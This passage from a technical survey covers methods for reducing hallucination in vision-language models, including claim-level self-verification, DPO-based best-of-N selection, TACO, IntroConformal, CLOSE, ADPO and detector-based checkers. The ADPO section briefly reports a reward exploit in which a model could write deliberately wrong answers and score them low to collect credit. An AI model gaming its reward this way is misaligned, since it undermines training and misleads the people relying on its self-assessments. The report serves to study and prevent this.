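Of the remaining pairs, 95% (0.63/0.66) are correct. Most of the verifier's mistakes cause a pair to be discarded instead of producing a wrong one. DPO trains on thousands of pairs, so occasional wrong ones matter little as long as they don't all favour the same kind of error.

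The student learned to write fewer false statements, but its verifier, LLaVA-NeXT, remained better at judging statements and at most other tasks. LLaVA-NeXT has a higher overall win rate on RefoMB, 35.4% against the student's 22.5%. In the preprint, it also answered more of AMBER's yes/no questions correctly (81.4% against 76.8%) and scored higher on MMStar, a 1,500-question test of perception and reasoning (51.6 against 35.4).

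### Learning from its own checks

Without feedback from a larger model, OmniLMM still reduced its hallucination rate on MHumanEval from 52.7% to 35.6%. It could improve because checking a claim uses the same knowledge as writing a description, but without the influence of earlier text. When the model writes a description, each sentence builds on the ones before it. After "a kitchen with a stove", a refrigerator is a likely next object whether or not the picture shows one. Peng and colleagues found that invented objects become more frequent towards the end of long captions. When the model checks a claim, it sees only the image and one short question.

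The checks don't need to be more accurate than the writing, as long as they are right more often than wrong when two samples disagree. If an answer has ten claims and each is true with probability 0.93, independently of the others, 52% of answers contain a false claim, which is about OmniLMM's rate before training. In the preprint, OmniLMM answered 86.5% of AMBER's yes/no questions correctly. Those questions are deliberately difficult, so the 93% and 86.5% figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model can write mostly true claims and still benefit from less accurate checks.

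Yu and colleagues also had LLaVA 1.5 7B label its own answers in an experiment that compared three judges. Each judge either graded whole answers on a list of criteria or checked single claims. They trained only LLaVA 1.5 7B on the resulting pairs.

| Judge | Whole answers: Object HalBench (%) | Whole answers: AMBER accuracy (%) | Single claims: Object HalBench (%) | Single claims: AMBER accuracy (%) |
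|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B (itself) | 48.4 | 54.5 | 39.5 | 77.4 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 46.7 | 57.5 | 33.0 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 58.4 | 74.5 | 20.6 | 80.5 |

Without training, LLaVA 1.5 had a hallucination rate of 53.6% on Object HalBench and an accuracy of 73.5% on AMBER's yes/no questions. Training it on its own grades of whole answers reduced object hallucination slightly but lowered yes/no accuracy almost to the level of guessing. Training it on its own checks of individual claims improved both. Splitting answers into claims therefore turned self-labelling from harmful to useful, at least for this model. Splitting had a larger effect with the 34B judge. Grading whole answers made object hallucination worse than it was without training, while checking claims reduced it by more than half.

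A stronger verifier still helps a great deal. Object hallucination fell by 14 points when LLaVA 1.5 checked its own claims and by 33 points when LLaVA-NeXT checked them. Yu and colleagues conclude that the method improves with the size of the verifier, but the three verifiers also differ in training data and design. High accuracy on yes/no questions doesn't seem to be enough, since OmniLMM scored higher than LLaVA-NeXT on AMBER in the preprint, 86.5% to 81.4%, but its labels were less useful.

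Self-labelling fails when a model makes the same mistake in writing and in checking. If OmniLMM tends to count three chairs where there are two, it will often write "three chairs" and then answer "yes" to "Are there three chairs?" Suppose it rejects the false claim only 20% of the time and the true claim 50% of the time. The probability of a correct pair is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and that of a wrong one is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so 80% of the pairs teach the model to count three. More rounds don't help because the same original model judges all of them. A separate verifier also makes mistakes, but they are less likely to coincide with the policy model's.

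### The claim to surpass GPT-4V

The RLAIF-V paper's title promises "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness", where trustworthiness means making few false statements about the image. For the 12B model, the claim holds on four benchmarks, though not equally well on each:

- **Object HalBench.** The 12B model hallucinated in 4.5% of its answers and GPT-4V in 13.6%, a clear difference.
- **MHumanEval.** The rates were 35.6% and 45.9%, or 52 and 67 answers out of 146. A gap of this size is on the edge of what chance could produce.
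- **AMBER's yes/no questions.** In the preprint, the 12B model was right on 88.0% and GPT-4V on 83.4%. But OmniLMM had already reached 86.5% before training, so RLAIF-V accounts for only a third of the lead.
- **RefoMB, fewer hallucinations.** The 12B model won 58.1% of comparisons on the 99 development instructions and 54.8% on the 261 test instructions. Together that is nearly 56%, a modest lead.

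The RefoMB average combines very different results across tasks. Over both sets, the 12B model won about 68% of comparisons with GPT-4V on fine visual detail but only about 32% on reading text in images. In 2024, GPT-4V was therefore the better choice for tasks such as reading an invoice aloud.

GPT-4V leads on MMHal-Bench, though in the preprint the difference in hallucination rate was a single answer out of 96. Its lead in usefulness is much larger. On RefoMB's overall criterion, the 12B model won only 28.3% of comparisons against GPT-4V on the development set and 25.9% on the test set. RefoMB's reference descriptions may favour GPT-4V somewhat, because annotators built them from drafts that started as GPT-4V's own descriptions. The preprint also reports large leads for GPT-4V on two tests that don't depend on those descriptions. GPT-4V scored 93.1 to the 12B model's 74.3 on LLaVA Bench,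 which covers conversation, description and reasoning, and 50.4 to 40.9 on MMStar.

RLAIF-V training raised the overall win rate from 18.5% to 28.3% for OmniLMM and from 16.2% to 22.5% for LLaVA 1.5. The rates stayed low because both models were much less capable than GPT-4V to begin with, and making fewer false statements closed only a small part of the gap.

The claim is much weaker for the 7B model. Its lead over GPT-4V on MHumanEval, 44.5% to 45.9% (lower is better), is about two answers out of 146. Its three-point lead on Object HalBench could also be due to chance. GPT-4V made fewer false statements on RefoMB and answered more of AMBER's questions correctly.

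### Tests by a rival team

Yu and colleagues report that RLAIF-V doesn't sacrifice performance on other tasks. In the preprint, the MMStar score rose from 33.3 to 35.4 for the 7B model and from 39.7 to 40.9 for the 12B model. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, but neither score fell.

Peng and colleagues tested the 7B model on a wider range of tasks. VQAv2 has short questions about everyday photographs, TextVQA requires reading text in the image, ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, and MM-Vet has open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades. Lower scores are better in the first two rows, and higher scores are better in the rest.

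| Test | LLaVA 1.5 7B | After RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination (%) | 52.7 | 7.8 |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | 35.5 | 15.7 |
| HallusionBench, questions correct (%) | 46.9 | 35.4 |
| VQAv2 (%) | 78.5 | 75.2 |
| TextVQA (%) | 58.2 | 55.1 |
| ScienceQA, questions with images (%) | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| MM-Vet | 31.0 | 29.9 |

Published Object HalBench hallucination rates for nominally the same RLAIF-V model differ by a factor of two, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret unless one team ran all the tests. Yu and colleagues report 10.5% for their own model, while Peng and colleagues measured 7.8% and Yang and colleagues 16.0%. Peng and colleagues had an interest in making their own method look better, but their set-up doesn't seem to have been unfair to RLAIF-V, since they measured a lower rate than Yu and colleagues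 did.

The losses on VQAv2 and TextVQA are about three points each, too large to be due to chance on tests with thousands of questions. Unfamiliar questions are an unlikely cause, because RLAIF-V took some of its training instructions from these same two datasets. The model's answers may have become longer or more cautious, which would lower its scores because these benchmarks compare short answers with those that people gave. Or repeated DPO may have damaged some of the model's ability to read and recognise. The results in Peng and colleagues' table are consistent with both explanations.

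The drop on HallusionBench is much larger, about 11 points or roughly 130 of its 1,129 questions. Its questions are yes-or-no, so LLaVA 1.5 scored close to chance before training, and its 35.4% after training is well below chance. A model can score below 50% by favouring one answer, or by giving replies that the grader can't classify as yes or no.

The preprint's AMBER results suggest that the 7B model did come to favour one answer. Its accuracy on the yes/no questions rose from 73.5% to 76.8%, and its F1 rose from 77.7% to 84.5%. F1 follows only one of the two answers, here called X. If both figures cover the same questions, together they determine how often the model was right with each answer:

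| Share of all AMBER yes/no questions | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly answered with X | 46 | 63 |
| Correctly answered with the other answer | 27 | 14 |

The share of questions answered with X therefore rose by about 31 percentage points. X is probably "no", since the training penalizes unsupported claims. The model's answers changed much more than its accuracy, which rose by three points. This change helped on AMBER because X was the right answer to most of its questions. For the 12B model, the same calculation gives a shift of only about three points, so the method doesn't always cause a large shift.

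Favouring one answer would explain the whole HallusionBench result only if that answer were correct for about a third of the questions, so unclear replies may have contributed. TPO, a related method that also builds its pairs from a model's own alternatives, had a similar problem and scored 40.1% in the same test. SENTINEL scored 47.6%, slightly above the original model. The amount of training could be the reason, because SENTINEL makes one pass over its data while RLAIF-V makes four passes in each of four rounds. Testing the model after each of RLAIF-V's rounds would be a simple way to find out.

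### Use on other models

Collecting pairs takes most of the computing time, so reusing them would save a lot. Yu and colleagues improved four models by training them on OmniLMM's pairs: LLaVA 1.5 7B and 13B, and two small models, MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2. The models improved on AMBER's yes/no questions as well as on descriptions.

This result seems to conflict with the case for fresh pairs, since none of the four models had written the answers it learned from. Both findings could hold if many models share the most common errors, such as adding a likely object to a familiar scene. Pairs from one model would then teach the others to avoid those errors, and a model would need its own samples mainly to correct its remaining errors. Yu and colleagues tested transfer only with pairs from the first round, when the common errors should be most frequent.

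Adding human corrections from RLHF-V to RLAIF-V's pairs reduced hallucination further, as did adding pairs from HA-DPO, which used GPT-4 to detect and rewrite hallucinations. A developer who already has some human corrections therefore has reason to keep using them alongside claim checks.

OpenBMB, the developer of OmniLMM, adopted this kind of training for its MiniCPM-V series, whose models are small enough to run on a phone. According to *MiniCPM-V* (2024), the first version was trained without it and hallucinated in 21.6% of its Object HalBench answers. The rate was 14.5% for MiniCPM-V 2.0 and 10.3% for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

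That progress can't all be attributed to claim checks. Version 2.0 also accepted images with about nine times as many pixels and had an extra stage of pre-training, and version 2.5 replaced a language model of 2 billion parameters with one of 8 billion. The report's list of training components also includes RLHF-V, so some of the preference data came from human corrections.

Yu and colleagues tested RLAIF-V only on models from 2023 and 2024, and research on preference training often still uses the oldest of them, LLaVA 1.5. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (April 2026), which has models learn from their own corrections, fine-tunes it in both sizes. Using the same model makes methods easier to compare, but a model that invents objects in half its descriptions has much more room to improve than a current one.

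Peng and colleagues applied SENTINEL to a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, released in 2025, and its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 15.0% to 4.7%. Its scores on HallusionBench, VQAv2, TextVQA, ScienceQA and MM-Vet changed by no more than 0.2 points. SENTINEL, like RLAIF-V, builds pairs from a model's own samples, so these results are some evidence that this part of the approach still works on a stronger model, at least for objects. The last stage of MiniCPM-V 4.5's training, also in 2025, still used claim checks.

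## Choosing among sampled answers at inference time

After training a model on claim checks, a developer can reduce hallucination further by spending more computation on each answer at inference time. Two approaches to this are easy to confuse because their names are similar.

One approach is best-of-N sampling with an implied reward. The system samples N answers, scores each one using the probabilities of a DPO-trained model, and returns the answer with the highest score. It doesn't split the new answers into claims or check them, because the score relies on what the model learned from earlier checks. The other approach checks the claims in each new answer and then acts on the doubtful ones. RLAIF-V uses the implied reward, while most of the work from 2025 and 2026 checks the new answers.

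### The reward implied by DPO

The objective behind DPO, a reward $r$ minus a KL penalty, has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every answer to the same input, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If the trained model $\pi_\theta$ is close to the solution, it can take the place of $\pi^*$. Written as a sum over the answer's $T$ tokens, the reward used for ranking is:

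$$r(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. A term is positive if training made that token more likely and negative if it made the token less likely. If training on the dog photograph and similar images made the model less likely to add a red cushion, the word "cushion" lowers the score.

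A sum also depends on how many terms it has. Suppose one answer mentions only the dog, and a longer one also describes the table and both chairs correctly. The numbers below are invented and use $\beta = 0.1$.

| Answer | Tokens | Average log-ratio per token | Reward as a sum | Reward divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | −0.3 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| Long | 40 | −0.1 | −0.40 | −0.01 |

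The short answer has the higher sum, even though training reduced the probability of its tokens more on average. Dividing each sum by the answer's length reverses the choice. Yu and colleagues use the length-normalized score, $\frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, because earlier work had found that the sum favors short answers.

When the trained 12B model chose the best of 64 answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B using the sum of log-ratios, the chosen answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. With the length correction, they were 3.9 words longer. The length bias could be different when a model scores its own answers, because the sum averaged over a model's own unrestricted samples equals $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, which is never negative, and positive terms make a sum grow with length.

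Averaging also has a weakness, because harmless extra text can dilute an error. An invented object with a log-ratio of −4 lowers the average by 0.1 in a 40-token answer but only by 0.05 in an 80-token one. Scoring answers by the proportion of rejected claims has a similar weakness.

### What best-of-N added to RLAIF-V

Yu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from the 7B model and 16 from the 12B model, limiting the numbers to control evaluation cost. They used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from a small set of the most probable ones. Each model scored its own answers. Lower values are better in the first four rows of the table, and higher values are better in the rest.

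| Measure (%) | 7B, one answer | 7B, best of 32 | 12B, one answer | 12B, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers | 10.5 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Object HalBench, mentions | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| MHumanEval, answers | 44.5 | 39.7 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers | 32.3 | 28.1 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| RefoMB development set, fewer hallucinations | 47.2 | 55.7 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
| RefoMB test set, fewer hallucinations | 44.4 | 48.7 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
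| RefoMB test set, better overall | 18.2 | 18.8 | 25.9 | 25.2 |

The gains on MHumanEval amount to seven answers out of 146 for the 7B model and nine for the 12B model. Either gain could be due to chance, and so could the 7B model's gain on Object HalBench. But nearly every measure of hallucination improved for both models, which makes a small real effect likely, although some of these measures share the same questions and so aren't independent. The gains on RefoMB's larger test set were about half those on the development set, and overall usefulness hardly changed.

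On Object HalBench, training cut the 7B model's hallucination rate by 44 points, and choosing among 32 sampled answers then cut it by only another 3.7. Choosing among samples also can't improve results on AMBER's yes/no questions or MMStar's multiple-choice questions, because those answers are a single token.

A simpler selection rule would be to return the answer to which a model assigns the highest probability, as measured by perplexity, $\exp(-\frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y))$, which is lower for more probable text. Yu and colleagues tried choosing by the perplexity of the trained 12B model and by that of OmniLMM, the model it came from. Choosing by the implied reward reduced object hallucination more than either, for both LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. The length-corrected reward is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-perplexities, reference minus trained. Stock phrases are probable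 under both models, so their contributions largely cancel and the difference isolates what training changed.

The experiment also shows that one trained model can choose among answers from other models. A developer who can't retrain a model could still use this kind of reward if both the trained model and its reference model are available.

### TACO: rewriting the answer

Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, check each new answer and rewrite it. Their method, TACO, has four steps:

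1. Claude, a proprietary language model from Anthropic, lists the objects, attributes and relations in the question and the answer, and turns each into a yes/no question.
2. Claude writes nine paraphrases of each question.
3. The vision-language model that wrote the answer answers all the paraphrases. The majority answer counts as the verdict, and its confidence is either the share of paraphrases that agree or an average weighted by the model's probabilities.
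4. Claude revises the original answer to fit the verdicts, without receiving the image.

The method uses paraphrases because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. On POPE, answers to different paraphrases disagreed more when the majority answer was wrong, so disagreement is a useful sign of error.

TACO removes every negative word from its questions. LLaVA 1.5 7B and CogVLM2, the two open models in the experiments, often gave inconsistent or random answers to questions such as "Are there no balls in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly. RLAIF-V's prompt keeps negative words, so its verdicts on negative claims may be unreliable for the same reason.

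The results below use the probability-weighted version with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | AMBER, answers with a hallucination (%) | AMBER coverage (%) | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 49.5 | 51.1 | 69 | 1.85 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B with TACO | 28.8 | 49.0 | 52 | 2.53 |
| CogVLM2 | 50.9 | 61.9 | 53 | 2.71 |
| CogVLM2 with TACO | 37.1 | 59.0 | 51 | 2.59 |

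TACO greatly reduced hallucination on AMBER but slightly reduced coverage. The starting hallucination rate for LLaVA 1.5 is much higher than the roughly 35% that other teams report. Liu and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, which may have added errors.

CogVLM2 gained almost nothing on MMHal-Bench, and its score fell slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that a language model can make an answer worse when it is already good. Their rewriting prompt probably adds to the risk, because it describes the verdicts as "ground truth answers". This gives Claude no basis for rejecting a wrong verdict, and Claude can't check the verdict against the image.

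A "no" can also give too little information for a correction. If the model answers "no" to "Is the bus red?", the colour is doubtful, but that answer doesn't provide the right one. Claude can only remove the colour, unless the answer to another question provided the right one.

### IntroConformal: removing claims under a guarantee

IntroConformal, by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, deletes doubtful claims instead of rewriting them. The model that wrote the answer receives the image and each claim, with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". The claim's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The method keeps claims that score at or above a threshold $\lambda$.

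It sets $\lambda$ on $n$ calibration answers whose claims already have true-or-false labels. For each candidate threshold, it calculates the share of false claims among those kept in each answer, then averages over the answers to get $\hat{R}(\lambda)$. A threshold passes if

$$\hat{R}(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha$$

The square root is a safety margin for the limited sample size, $\alpha$ is the target error rate, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Atabuzzaman and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 0.1 and used 400 answers, which gives a margin of 0.054. A threshold therefore passes only if at most 4.6% of the kept claims are false on average. The method uses the lowest threshold that passes.

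Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. After a correction for up to 20,000 thresholds, the upper bound on the expected share of false claims among those kept is 17% instead of 10%, and it holds with probability at least 90%.

This guarantee depends on several conditions:

- New images and prompts must come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A threshold set on everyday photographs guarantees nothing for invoices.
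- The model must stay the same. Any further training or version change requires a new calibration.
- "False" means false according to the calibration labels. GPT-5.4 labelled the claims for two of the three tasks, and one human reviewer agreed with it on 86% of 372 claims.

Random labelling mistakes make the method stricter but don't break the guarantee. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, the share of LLaVA 1.5 answers that had every claim removed rose from 25% to 77%. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because the threshold may be too low if a certain kind of false claim is regularly labelled as true.

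An answer that loses all its claims counts as having no errors, which lowers the average error. On photographs, LLaVA 1.5 had an average error of 5.4%, but a quarter of its answers were empty, and the average for the rest was 7.2%. With that many empty answers, a 17% limit on average error would allow an average of nearly 23% in the others.

| Model, on COCO photographs | Average share of false claims kept (%) | Answers left empty (%) | False claims removed (%) | Removed claims that were false (%) |
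|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 5.4 | 25 | 97.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.5 | 0 | 85.2 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.6 | 0 | 79.4 | 11.6 |

The last column shows that most of the claims the method deleted were true, including nearly nine in ten for Qwen3-VL. In the pizza example, the method deleted a correct claim about a wine glass because it scored 0.927, below the threshold of 0.940. The newer models make fewer false claims, but their yes/no probabilities are also worse at identifying them. A true claim scored higher than a false one 82% of the time for LLaVA 1.5, but only 70% for Qwen3-VL.

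Still, the yes/no score worked better than scores from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. With CLIP scores and the same target, 57% of the LLaVA 1.5 answers ended up empty.

### CLOSE: blocking objects while the model writes

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) intervenes while the model is writing a caption, whereas TACO and IntroConformal act only on finished answers. When a new kind of object appears in the caption, the system pauses and asks the model "Is there a *X* in this image?", showing it the image but not the caption so far.

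On LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the probability of "yes" was higher for a real object than for an invented one 90 to 95% of the time. But the scale differed greatly between models. To refuse 35% of object mentions, the system would need a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA 1.5 and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL. CLOSE therefore compares each mention with earlier ones and uses its rank:

$$\text{risk} = 0.7\,R(1-p) + 0.3\,R(s)$$

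Here $p$ is the probability of "yes" and $R$ is the share of stored mentions with a lower value. The second score, $s$, comes from a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states (the numbers inside its layers) as input. The classifier is trained without human labels, on mentions that look especially safe or risky by four internal signals, such as how little the hidden state changes when a grey image replaces the photograph.

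The user chooses a refusal rate $q$. With $q$ at 20%, CLOSE refuses an object mention if its risk is higher than that of 80% of the stored mentions. It then goes back to the point before the object, bans the word and lets the model continue. The model often still generates a word for the object. In one example, the model wrote "bowel" after CLOSE refused "bowl", so CLOSE also needs a table of misspellings and synonyms. If refusals continue, CLOSE deletes the sentence.

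Wang and Lai tested several refusal rates on 500 COCO images.

| Model | Mentions to refuse (%) | Captions with a hallucination (%) | Coverage (%) | Time relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0 | 50.0 | 80.1 | 1.00 |
| | 20 | 29.2 | 77.8 | 1.18 |
| | 40 | 6.6 | 63.0 | 1.20 |
| | 50 | 3.6 | 53.7 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0 | 57.8 | 78.8 | 1.00 |
| | 20 | 31.8 | 76.2 | 1.07 |
| | 35 | 24.4 | 66.7 | 1.07 |

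A refusal rate of 20% is a good tradeoff for both models, since higher rates mostly remove real objects. The simple yes/no question accounts for most of the reduction in hallucinations. At 20%, it cut LLaVA 1.5's hallucinated objects from 431 to 210, and adding the classifier brought them to 183.

Qwen3-VL's measured hallucination rate seems to level off at about 24%. Of the 137 remaining hallucinations, 123 were mistakes by the scoring program, which counts the colour orange as a fruit and "seated" as a seat. Without these and similar errors, the rate was 2.6%.

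CLOSE also benefits from checking the same list of objects that the benchmark counts. On 500 AMBER images, it removed every listed hallucination that the judges found in Qwen3-VL's captions, but hallucinations outside the list rose from 153 to 210. When Wang and Lai extended the check to a much larger vocabulary, total hallucinations fell from 312 to 9, but the captions also lost 24% of the real objects. Claude Opus 5.5 judged these results. CLOSE doesn't check colours, counts or positions, and its setting controls how many mentions it refuses, not how many errors remain.

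### ADPO: one model that answers and scores

Best-of-N selection depends on a good score, which a model can learn to give its own answers. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) train a single model to write an answer and then a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that answer is to be correct. The system samples several answers and returns the one with the highest number. Their method, ADPO, doesn't split answers into claims, so a doubtful detail can only lower the score of the whole answer.

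At first, the model earned a reward when its score fell on the correct side of a fixed threshold. As training progressed, most answers were correct, so a high score usually earned the reward. Within 17 steps, nearly every answer received a score of 1, which made the scores useless for choosing among answers.

ADPO rewards correct ordering instead. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each one is compared with those of different quality:

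$$R_i^p = \frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{j\in C_i} \mathbb{1}\{(s_i-s_j)(R_i^a-R_j^a) > 0\}$$

$C_i$ is the set of answers that differ in quality from answer $i$, $s$ is the model's score, and $R^a$ is the reward for the answer itself. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the better answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer that scores 0.6 ranks above one wrong answer but below the other, so its ordering reward is 0.5.

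When the ordering reward was added to the answer reward, the model could write an obviously wrong answer, give it a low score and earn credit for judging it correctly. ADPO therefore calculates the two training signals separately, so that the answer reward changes only how the model writes the answer and the ordering reward changes only how it writes the score.

On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, ADPO scored 62.4% with one answer and 65.0% with the best of eight. A model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 62.2% with one answer and 62.9% with a majority vote over eight. When that GRPO model judged its own eight answers in a separate step, it scored 60.8%, so choosing among several answers with a poor judge can be less accurate than generating just one.

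Qiu and colleagues tested ADPO on mathematics, locating objects and operating phones, but not on hallucination benchmarks. Training with ADPO also requires known correct answers. For free-form descriptions, claim checks could supply the reward instead, but the verifier's mistakes would then affect both the answers and the scores.

### Cost per answer

The table shows the estimated extra work for one answer with ten claims. The counts follow from each method's design, and each team measured its own times on different hardware and tasks.

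| Method | Response to doubt | Extra work per answer | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V, best of 32 | returns another answer | 31 more answers, plus scoring by two models | – |
| TACO | rewrites | about 90 yes/no answers and 13 calls to Claude | – |
| IntroConformal | deletes the claim | splitting and 10 yes/no checks | – |
| CLOSE | blocks the object | one question per kind of object, plus rewriting | 1.07 to 1.50 times normal |
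| ADPO, best of 8 | returns another answer | 7 more answers and 8 short scores | 2.6 seconds, against 2.1 for a majority vote |

Sampling eight answers in parallel saves time but still takes about eight times the computation of sampling one. The same eight answers took 5.6 seconds with a separate judging step, so writing the score along with the answer saved more than half the time. RLAIF-V's implied reward saves work in a similar way because it needs only token probabilities, whereas checking 32 answers with ten claims each would take 320 verdicts.

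Checking the claims in one description takes much less compute than writing 31 more descriptions. Best-of-N makes more sense when answers are short or when deleting a claim would make the answer useless. It also leaves the text intact, while IntroConformal returns separate claims.

### When all the samples are wrong

Choosing among samples, like training on them, can't fix an error that every sample contains. The more errors there are to avoid, the fewer samples avoid them all. If six independent errors each appear in half the samples, only one answer in 64 is free of them on average, and a set of 32 samples has about a 40% chance of containing such an answer.

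Deleting claims can work even when every sampled answer contains a hallucination. CLOSE or IntroConformal can remove a hallucinated third chair that appears in every answer, as long as the model answers "no" when asked about it. Neither method can add something that the model never mentions.

Wang and Lai found that models often repeat their mistake when asked about an object they invented, answering "yes" for 38 to 56% of such objects. CLOSE's hidden-state classifier caught some of these inventions, ranking 68 to 82% of the most confident ones among the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with 17 to 29% of the real objects that the model also accepted. The gain over simply asking the model was small, with 22 fewer hallucinations on COCO across four models at the same refusal rate.

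Shared errors may also explain why the 12B RLAIF-V model stayed at 4.5% on Object HalBench with 16 samples. It learned from its own checks and then chose among its answers using a reward based on those checks, so an object it wrongly accepts could pass at every stage. Scoring mistakes like those Wang and Lai found are another possible cause.

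## Object detectors and other vision tools as verifiers

A model that checks its own claims can accept the same invented object every time. An object detector is less likely to share the mistake because it doesn't write text that continues from earlier sentences. It takes an image and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Older detectors recognise only a fixed list of categories. Open-vocabulary detectors such as GroundingDINO accept any object name as text, so a program can give them the nouns from a caption and check which of those objects they find.

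### Woodpecker and UniHD

In October 2023, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, used a detector to correct finished answers. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5, a text-only model from OpenAI, lists the main objects in the answer.
2. It writes questions about their attributes, such as colour, action and position.
3. GroundingDINO finds out whether each object is present and how many there are. BLIP-2, an open model that answers questions about images, handles the attribute questions.
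4. The results become plain statements, such as "There is no cushion."
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the answer to fit these statements and adds the box coordinates of each object.

Yin and colleagues tested four open models on POPE's yes/no questions about objects, with 300 questions in each setting. On the hardest setting, the models started between 55% and 73% accuracy and ended between 81% and 83%. Models of such different quality could hardly finish so close together unless the detector was supplying most of the answers. The corrected results are therefore a rough measure of the detector itself, although GPT-3.5 wrote the final text. The published precision and recall imply these rates:

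| Absent objects in the questions | Present objects accepted (%) | Absent objects accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 77–79 | 3–7 |
| Chosen because they often appear with the objects present | 77–80 | 13–17 |

Woodpecker rejected about one in five everyday objects that were present. On the random questions, it lowered the share of present objects accepted for LLaVA from 84% to 79%, so correction removed some true statements. Woodpecker also accepted objects labelled absent more often when they suited the scene. Some of these may have been present but unlabelled, since an unlabelled object is more likely to be one that suits the scene, such as a chair in a dining room.

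On MME, a yes/no benchmark that scores each skill out of 200, Woodpecker raised LLaVA's score from 95 to 160 on counting and from 78 to 155 on colour, but only from 53 to 55 on position. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is weak at judging positions and that GPT-3.5 may not be able to work them out from box coordinates.

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) presents UniHD, which uses more tools and checks claims without correcting them. GPT-4V or Gemini reads each claim and writes a query for every tool that could help. GroundingDINO looks for objects, MAERec reads text in the image, and a web search checks facts about the world. GPT-4V or Gemini also answers questions about attributes, then uses all the evidence to give a verdict and a reason for each claim.

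The table shows what these tools can settle, with invented claims as examples.

| Claim | Tool | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cushion. | detector | a box or no box | it misses a small cushion |
| There are three chairs. | detector | the number of boxes | one chair hides another |
| The dog is brown. | question-answering model | a short answer | it misreads the image |
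| The dog is under the table. | question-answering model | a short answer | boxes alone rarely separate "under" from "in front of" |
| The sign reads "Airport". | text reader | the letters and their position | the letters are blurred |
| The tower opened in 1889. | web search | passages from web pages | the picture shows a different tower |

On MHaluBench, GPT-4V found 85% of the hallucinated claims with the tools and 80% without. It improved most clearly on text in images and on world knowledge, where it lacked information that a tool could supply. It improved very little on attribute claims, which is unsurprising because GPT-4V was both the judge and the tool. Chen and colleagues show a case in which a tool supplied correct evidence but GPT-4V kept its original, wrong verdict.

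Both systems depend on OpenAI or Google models and run several programs for every answer. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) lists reliance on external models and limited efficiency among the remaining problems with such checkers. *OmniHallu* (2026) found that some kinds of input still need their own form of verification.

### From checking while writing to training

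SENTINEL, which Peng and colleagues published in July 2025, uses detectors to make preference pairs. They first tried a version without training, in which LLaVA 1.5 7B wrote five candidates for each sentence, GroundingDINO checked the objects in them, and the program kept a candidate without invented objects before moving to the next sentence. This reduced the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 33.5% and the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 35.5% to 26.8%.

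This made the model much slower, mainly because it had to write five sentences for each one it kept. The detector added little time. Training moves the sampling to a single stage before deployment, so the deployed model writes at its normal speed.

The training data come from about 4,000 images in Visual Genome, a public collection, without its labels. For each image, SENTINEL repeats the following steps until the description ends:

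1. The model samples several versions of the next sentence, given the image, the prompt and the text so far.
2. A scene-graph parser, a small program that turns a sentence into triples, extracts the objects.
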